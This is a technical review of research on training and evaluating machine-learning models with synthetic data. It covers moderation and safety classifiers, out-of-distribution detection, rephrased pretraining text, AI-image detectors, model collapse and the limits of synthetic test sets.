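*PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system that detects toxic chat in the game World of Tanks. The researchers first asked a language model to write training messages directly, but the results were too generic to pass for the short, slang-heavy chat of real players. They then had the model paraphrase real messages and filtered out any paraphrases that gave away the label. The system worked best on real chat when these paraphrases made up 5% of the training data. At 7% to 10%, it overfitted to synthetic patterns.

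Generated examples can also make a classifier too confident. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) trained classifiers to identify a chatbot's reason for refusing a request, using synthetic refusals that each had exactly one correct reason. On refusals labelled by four people, the classifiers often gave one reason almost 100% probability. A real refusal may have two plausible reasons, and a classifier trained only on clear-cut cases has no examples of that ambiguity to learn from. The classifiers also chose "training data limits" too often, which the paper attributes to generic examples of that category.

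### Moderation and safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, which check messages to and from a chatbot for harmful content, often learn from synthetic text because real examples are scarce and unpleasant to collect. According to *BARRED* (2026), developers usually mix synthetic text with curated data. The paper names low diversity and wrong labels as the main obstacles to training on synthetic text alone. Wrong labels can arise when a language model refuses to write a harmful message and the refusal enters the training set labelled as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes classifiers developed by Anthropic, therefore recommends filtering out refusals and off-topic responses. It also recommends including real traffic in the evaluation.

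*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a rare test of a later version of that system on real user messages. The trial ran for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. A first check that used little compute sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries. Training on synthetic text evidently did not make the system flag large numbers of ordinary messages.

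The refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful messages the system let through, which are the errors to expect if real harmful messages are less explicit than generated ones. People would have to label a sample of the accepted messages to estimate that number. Harmful messages are so rare that a random sample would need to be very large, so the sample should favour messages that the classifier scored as borderline.

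*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that moderation models that did well on synthetic hate-speech benchmarks did badly on real tweets, missing many hateful ones. One of them, LlamaGuard, labelled an openly hostile tweet about immigrants as safe. The paper suggests that the models had overfitted to synthetic text with predictable grammar. But the synthetic benchmarks may be easier for any model, whatever its training data.

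Human-written training data can also come from the wrong setting. *Opir* (2026) describes earlier work on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. In that work, toxicity classifiers trained on social media posts did much worse on the conversations. A developer choosing between old social media posts and generated chatbot conversations therefore faces a distribution shift either way, and needs some labelled real conversations to find out which shift is smaller.

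### Synthetic stand-ins for out-of-distribution text

A toxicity classifier trained on online comments will still score a maths problem for toxicity. Out-of-distribution detection aims to flag such inputs. Some methods use the classifier's own output, for example by flagging inputs when its confidence is low. Others train a detector on examples of out-of-distribution text, but developers rarely know in advance what people will send.

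In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to write out-of-distribution examples. They trained Llama 2 13B to sort text into three classes: acceptable, harmful and out-of-distribution. For comparison, they trained other detectors on the original out-of-distribution datasets. The in-distribution text for all the detectors came from existing datasets, either Civil Comments (online comments) or one harm category of BeaverTails (chatbot prompts and responses).

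The table shows each detector's false-positive rate, which is the share of out-of-distribution text it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution text. The last column shows the best of four methods that use no out-of-distribution examples.

| In-distribution text | Out-of-distribution text | Original examples | Synthetic examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
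| Civil Comments | Python problems | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews | 0.1% | 10.2% | 61.9% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen | 4.8% | 12.7% | 83.8% |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.5% |
| BeaverTails | Python problems | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 22.0% | 55.8% | 89.7% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 50.6% | 66.4% | 91.7% |

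Synthetic examples worked as well as original ones for maths and code, which look nothing like the in-distribution text. For text more like the in-distribution text, synthetic examples were clearly worse than original ones but still much better than none. A language model wrote ToxiGen too, so the ToxiGen row is not a test on human writing.

The original examples came from the same dataset as the test texts, so they matched them in topic, length and format. This match, rather than human authorship, may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of examples. Training the other detector on human-written film reviews from a different website would make the comparison fairer.

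For Civil Comments, people wrote the in-distribution text and Llama generated all the synthetic examples, so a detector could also learn to recognise Llama's style instead of unfamiliar content. Fake-news detectors similarly learned to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign of falsehood. Such a detector would accept human-written film reviews as in-distribution and might reject an ordinary comment that someone had polished with a language model. Adding generated in-distribution comments to the training data would make style much less useful for separating the two classes.

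Abbas and colleagues wrote their prompts with each test set in mind, which a developer could not do for unexpected inputs. In a further experiment that partly addresses this limitation, a detector trained on synthetic imitations of ToxiGen and the maths problems also rejected the Python problems, although no training example imitated them. But code may be an easy case because it looks so different from online comments.

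Adding a third class can lower the classifier's accuracy on its main task. With sexual content, drugs and weapons as the out-of-distribution text, accuracy on the original harm labels was 83.5% without a third class, 73.5% with one trained on original examples and 68.9% with one trained on synthetic examples. On most of the other pairs, accuracy changed by less than five points.

### Pretraining on generated and rephrased text

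Synthetic pretraining text comes in two main kinds. A language model can write new documents, such as a textbook chapter on baking, from a topic or outline, or it can rephrase existing web pages, such as by turning a recipe into questions and answers. The facts in a new document come mostly from the model, while a rephrased page keeps much of the human author's content. Rephrasing should therefore preserve more of the range of what people write about, though not their style.

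Microsoft's phi models, released from 2023 onwards, made the textbook approach well known. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) credit them with pioneering it for production models. According to the paper, Phi-4's developers argue that such text particularly improves reasoning, but acknowledge weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of hallucination.

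To compare human-written and synthetic text, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced the synthetic text. It rephrased Common Crawl pages, either in a clear encyclopedia style or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from outlines based on Common Crawl. The team measured each trained model's loss (how badly it predicted the next token) on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of existing English text.

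Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on the original web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was notably worse. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks remained worse.

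In the same study, the best share of synthetic text was consistently about 30% for encyclopedia-style rephrasing. For synthetic textbooks, it was often under 5% with small models and small amounts of data, and rose with scale. Text from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion.

Missing vocabulary explains only part of these results. Synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl, and models had higher loss on words that were common in the test text but rare in training. But Common Crawl, which had the widest range of words and the word frequencies closest to the test text, still gave worse results than the best mixtures. Kang and colleagues see a trade-off between quality and diversity. Their web text was unfiltered, so rephrasing may have helped partly by cleaning it up. The benefit could be smaller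 when compared with carefully filtered web pages.

Rephrasing also changes document length. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rephrased documents averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the web collection, partly because the generator was limited to 1,024 tokens. A model trained mostly on such text would be trained less on long documents, and average loss over short passages might not reveal any resulting weakness.

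### Benchmark scores and ordinary text

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger baseline. They had small language models rephrase filtered web pages into four formats, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM, the best-performing collection of ordinary web text, gave an average score of 13.77.

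| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding web text clearly helped in three of the four formats. In the fourth, maths problems, the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. All four mixtures scored higher than both DCLM and the filtered web pages used for their web half, which scored 11.82 on their own.

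Uniform text was less useful here too. Maths text from SmolLM2, another small model, gave better benchmark scores than text from Qwen 3, even though Qwen 3 followed the prompt perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs and only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3 began with "Problem:". Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to this repetition, although SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically to rewrite text.

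Models trained on synthetic text scored higher on average than those trained on web text, but lower on some benchmarks. With SmolLM2 as the generator, models trained on the table format scored 18.72 points higher than those trained on DCLM on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, they scored 7.66, compared with 9.25 for DCLM. They also scored lower on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge.

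The prompt for the table format asks for a question and answer about each table, so the training text resembles SQuAD much more than most web pages do. The gain on SQuAD alone adds about 1.6 points to a 12-benchmark average. The table version of FinePhrase, the dataset the team built with the same generator, beat DCLM by 3.41 points overall, so SQuAD may account for nearly half of its advantage. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with "benchmark-format alignment". Practice at answering questions about a text is useful for a chatbot, but the resulting gain on SQuAD doesn't show that the model has become better at reading a forum thread or a rambling email.

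The choice of measure may also explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about the best share of synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest benchmark scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend based on loss on existing text. The studies also used different generators, formats and web text, which could explain the difference too. Measuring both loss on human writing and benchmark scores for the same models would show how much the choice of measure matters.

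## Training and testing on synthetic data

A model trained on generated images can still face a distribution shift when it is applied to other generated images. Generated images vary with the generator, its version, the prompts, the settings and any later processing of the files. The new images are in-distribution only if all of these roughly match those of the training images.

The best measurements of these differences come from detectors, classifiers that separate generated images from photographs. Researchers often train a detector on images from one or two generators and test it on images from others. If all generators left the same traces, a detector would work equally well on each.

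### Detectors on unseen generators

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, trained 11 detectors on images from two older generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The training images showed only cars, cats, chairs and horses. Their benchmark, AIGIBench, has 25 sets of generated images, each paired with an equal number of photographs. Two of the sets come from social media and AI art sites, and the rest come from named generators and face-swapping tools.

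The table shows the share of generated images that four of the detectors caught. The last column gives the share of photographs they wrongly flagged, averaged over all 25 sets.

| Detector | ProGAN (seen) | FLUX.1-dev | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3 | Social media | Photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.1% | 69.1% | 27.9% | 11.8% | 13.4% | 4.3% |
| CLIPDetection | 98.9% | 86.6% | 84.2% | 75.2% | 55.5% | 26.7% |
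| LaDeDa | 99.7% | 99.3% | 92.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
| SAFE | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.0% | 1.8% | 16.4% | 3.2% |

All 11 detectors caught at least 94% of the images from ProGAN, the generator they were trained on. The detectors in GenSyn10, which were also tested on the generators used in training, did similarly well. A single detector could be nearly perfect on one unseen generator and nearly useless on another. All 11 did worse on DALL-E 3 than on FLUX.1-dev. This may be partly because DALL-E 3 is an online service, which could compress or resize images before delivering them.

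These results probably overstate how much differences between generators matter for other tasks, because an object classifier can ignore most of the traces that detectors rely on. A more direct test for object recognition would be to train a classifier on one generator's images and test it on another's, using the same prompts for both.

### Versions, release dates and users

In *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors*, Bernabeu-Pérez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla (2024) trained five detectors with the same network design, each on photographs and images from a different generator. They tested each detector on small patches of images from all five generators. The table shows the share of generated patches that each detector caught.

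| Training generator | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Midjourney 1–2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | 98.3% | 39.7% | 68.2% | 49.8% | 40.4% |
| Midjourney 1–2 (2022) | 17.6% | 99.1% | 73.1% | 31.4% | 51.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 33.5% | 59.1% | 97.6% | 51.3% | 68.0% |
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | 27.6% | 50.7% | 70.2% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
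| Midjourney 5–6 (2023) | 26.1% | 62.7% | 64.8% | 91.8% | 99.3% |

A new version of a generator can differ greatly from the old one. The detector trained on Stable Diffusion XL caught only a third of the patches from Stable Diffusion 1.x, and the one trained on early Midjourney caught about half of those from later Midjourney.

The team concludes that release date matters most, and that detectors trained on newer generators generalise better. Much of the evidence for the second claim comes from the detectors trained on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5–6, which each caught over 90% of the other generator's patches. These two detectors averaged about 50% on the remaining three generators, no better than the Stable Diffusion 1.x detector did on unseen generators. The DALL-E 3 and Midjourney images are all JPEG files published by the same Hugging Face account, so they may have similarities unrelated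 to release year.

The team then trained a detector called SuSy on all five generators. An earlier version had caught 98% to 100% of patches in held-out images from the training collections. SuSy caught 74% to 89% when other people had made the images with the same generators. On unseen generators, its detection rate ranged from 25% for DALL-E 2 to 94% for FLUX.1.

SuSy's high score on FLUX.1 partly reflects its tendency to label large images synthetic. It also flagged 69% of the patches from a small set of authentic photographs found online. When the team resized every image to 400 pixels and tested only the central patch, the false-positive rate on those photographs fell to 26%, but the detection rate on FLUX.1 also fell to 85%.

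Even one version of one generator can produce very different test sets. Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues ran six other detectors on two collections of DALL-E 3 images. The detector DIMD caught 62% of one collection and none of the other, while LGrad caught 3% of the first and 35% of the second, so neither collection was harder for every detector. The average difference was 28 percentage points. Prompts and settings could contribute, and so could file format, since one collection is in JPEG and the other in PNG.

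### Compression, resizing and blur

Processing images after generation can change a detector's results as much as changing the generator. Li and colleagues compressed the AIGIBench images as JPEGs at quality 50. Averaged over all 25 sets, SAFE's detection rate for generated images fell from 63% to zero. Eight of the 11 detectors, including SAFE, detected 1.5% or less of the generated images and labelled almost every compressed image a photograph. Halving each image's size and then restoring it reduced SAFE's detection rate to 16% but raised LGrad's from 40% to 57%.

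In the SuSy study, JPEG compression barely changed a detector's accuracy at identifying which generator made an image, which fell from 90.9% to 90.2%. The study used its software's default compression setting, so the compression may have been light. Gaussian blur reduced accuracy to 54.7%, but training on blurred images raised it to 81.9%. A developer whose model will process images copied from social media should therefore compress, resize and blur some of the training images.

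### How a rare category disappears

Synthetic data can also drift if each model learns from the previous one's output. Suppose a generator learns from 100 pictures of blackbirds, one of which shows an albino, and reproduces the proportions perfectly. The next generator learns from 100 pictures drawn at random from the first one's output. The chance that none of them shows an albino is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the second generator gives albinos a probability of zero, and no later generator in the chain can produce them.

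The sample could also contain two or three albinos, which would make them more common in the next round. On average their share stays at 1%, but later rounds can undo an increase and can't bring albinos back once they are lost. The chance that they are gone after two rounds is about 53%, and it approaches 99% in the long run. In the remaining 1% of cases, albinos eventually replace all the other blackbirds. With 1,000 pictures, ten of them albinos, the chance of losing them in the first round is only about 1 in 23,000. Larger samples delay the loss but don't change its long-run probability.

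In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term "model collapse" for the degeneration of models trained on earlier models' output. In early collapse, the model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They name finite sampling as the main cause. Errors can also come from the training procedure or from a model that is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks.

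Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles reduced its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the training set, and these continuations became the next model's training data. Over nine such rounds, perplexity on the real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

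In a second version, each round kept a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The models in that version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole improvement. In both versions, the models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Beam search favours common phrasing even without sampling error, so the models might have lost rare phrasings more slowly with random sampling.

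### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that new web pages are usually added to old ones instead of replacing them. They trained successive small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on the test stories rose when each round's generated stories replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the earlier data.

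Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the team replaced the old data with equally large sets of purely generated stories. Error still rose, though more slowly, so the original stories mattered as well as the quantity of data.

For a linear model, the team proved that error stays bounded under accumulation. By round i, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the training data, so its random error has a weight of about 1/i and adds about 1/i² to the squared error. The table gives the approximate error as a multiple of the first model's.

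| Training data | Error after n rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest generated data only, fixed amount | n | 10 |
| Newest generated data only, growing amount | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n | 2.9 |
| Original and all generated data | at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² | 1.5 |

The first two sums grow without limit, while the third never exceeds about 1.64.

The experiments are less conclusive about natural data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "original" stories are synthetic. When the team trained image generators on photographs of faces, error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Shumailov and colleagues would call this early collapse. In their theoretical section, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit as collapse, so part of the disagreement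 is about the definition.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments found the same contrast in three further settings, including the fine-tuning of language models. *Collapse or Thrive* confirmed that replacing all real data causes collapse, and *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* found that accumulating data prevents it.

Critics question how well accumulation protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that it only delays collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This result is compatible with the proof for linear models, because an error that stops falling is still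 bounded. It also doesn't rule out practical benefits, such as the faster pretraining that Kang and colleagues achieved with one-third rephrased text.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, clarify the role of fresh real data. In their setting, a model repeatedly estimates the mean and covariance of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution from all the data accumulated so far, without knowing which examples are real. Each round adds a batch in which a share α is synthetic. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when this sum is infinite:

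Σ (1 − αₜ) × (size of batch t ÷ size of all data after adding it).

Each term in the sum is the share of fresh real examples in the whole collection. With batches of constant size, the newest batch's share of the collection shrinks like 1/t. If a fixed fraction of each batch is real, however small, the sum is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so the estimates converge to the true values. If that fraction itself falls like 1/t, the terms shrink like 1/t² and the sum is finite, so the estimates don't converge to the true values. With no fresh real data, keeping the original data holds the mean's expected squared error within twice its starting value, but the error never falls to zero.

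Convergence can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the mean converges at the best possible rate, and halving its squared error takes about twice as many rounds. If 90% is synthetic, the same recursion implies that halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds. Dolezal and colleagues estimate that about 35% of new websites are AI-generated or AI-assisted, which would be below the 50% threshold. But a Gaussian has no rare categories to lose, and language models are far more complex, so 50% is not a safe limit for real training sets.

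Discarding old data makes fresh data less effective. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) trained each model on fresh real samples and the latest model's output, discarding data from earlier rounds. With 10% real data, errors built up and the output drifted steadily away from the original distribution. The type of model also differs, but the contrast fits the theory, in which old real examples keep correcting later estimates.

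### Synthetic test sets

A synthetic test set can share the training set's omissions, as with the customer messages in the previous section. Shumailov and colleagues could see the damage from model collapse because they tested every model on the original Wikipedia text. Their later models also produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability. If they had tested each model on newly generated text, its score might have held steady or improved while its performance on human writing got worse.

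Omissions shared by the training and test data can also make the worse of two models look better. Suppose 6% of the animals a classifier will be used on belong to breeds the generator never draws. Classifier A, trained on the generator's images, correctly classifies 96% of animals from the other breeds and none from the missing ones. Classifier B, trained on more varied images, correctly classifies 93% of animals from every breed. On test images from the same generator, A scores 96% and B scores 93%, but in actual use A's accuracy falls to about 90% while B's stays at 93%.

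| Classifier | Synthetic test | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 0.94 × 96% = 90% |
| B | 93% | 93% |

A test on synthetic data can favour one model even though another performs better in use. Error on synthetic data can still be a rough guide to error on real data, as it was for the 90 networks that Odunlami and colleagues trained.

Testing on a second generator can show whether a model depends on the first one's quirks. It may not reveal which cases the first one omits, because generators trained on similar web data may omit the same ones. Controlled tests can also leave out the processing that images undergo online. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors do very well on controlled benchmarks but struggle with images from social media. This is indirect evidence about synthetic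 test sets, since detector benchmarks also contain photographs.

Generated test images are most useful for checking weaknesses that developers can think of. If a classifier fails on 50 generated albino blackbirds that people recognise easily, the developer has probably found a problem. Success is weaker evidence that the classifier can recognise real albinos, because photographs of them may be more varied than the generated images. A random sample of natural data can reveal failures that nobody thought to generate. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 300 random photographs, its true error rate is probably below 1%. But a category that makes up 1% of photographs would appear only about three times in that sample, so rare categories need their own test photographs.
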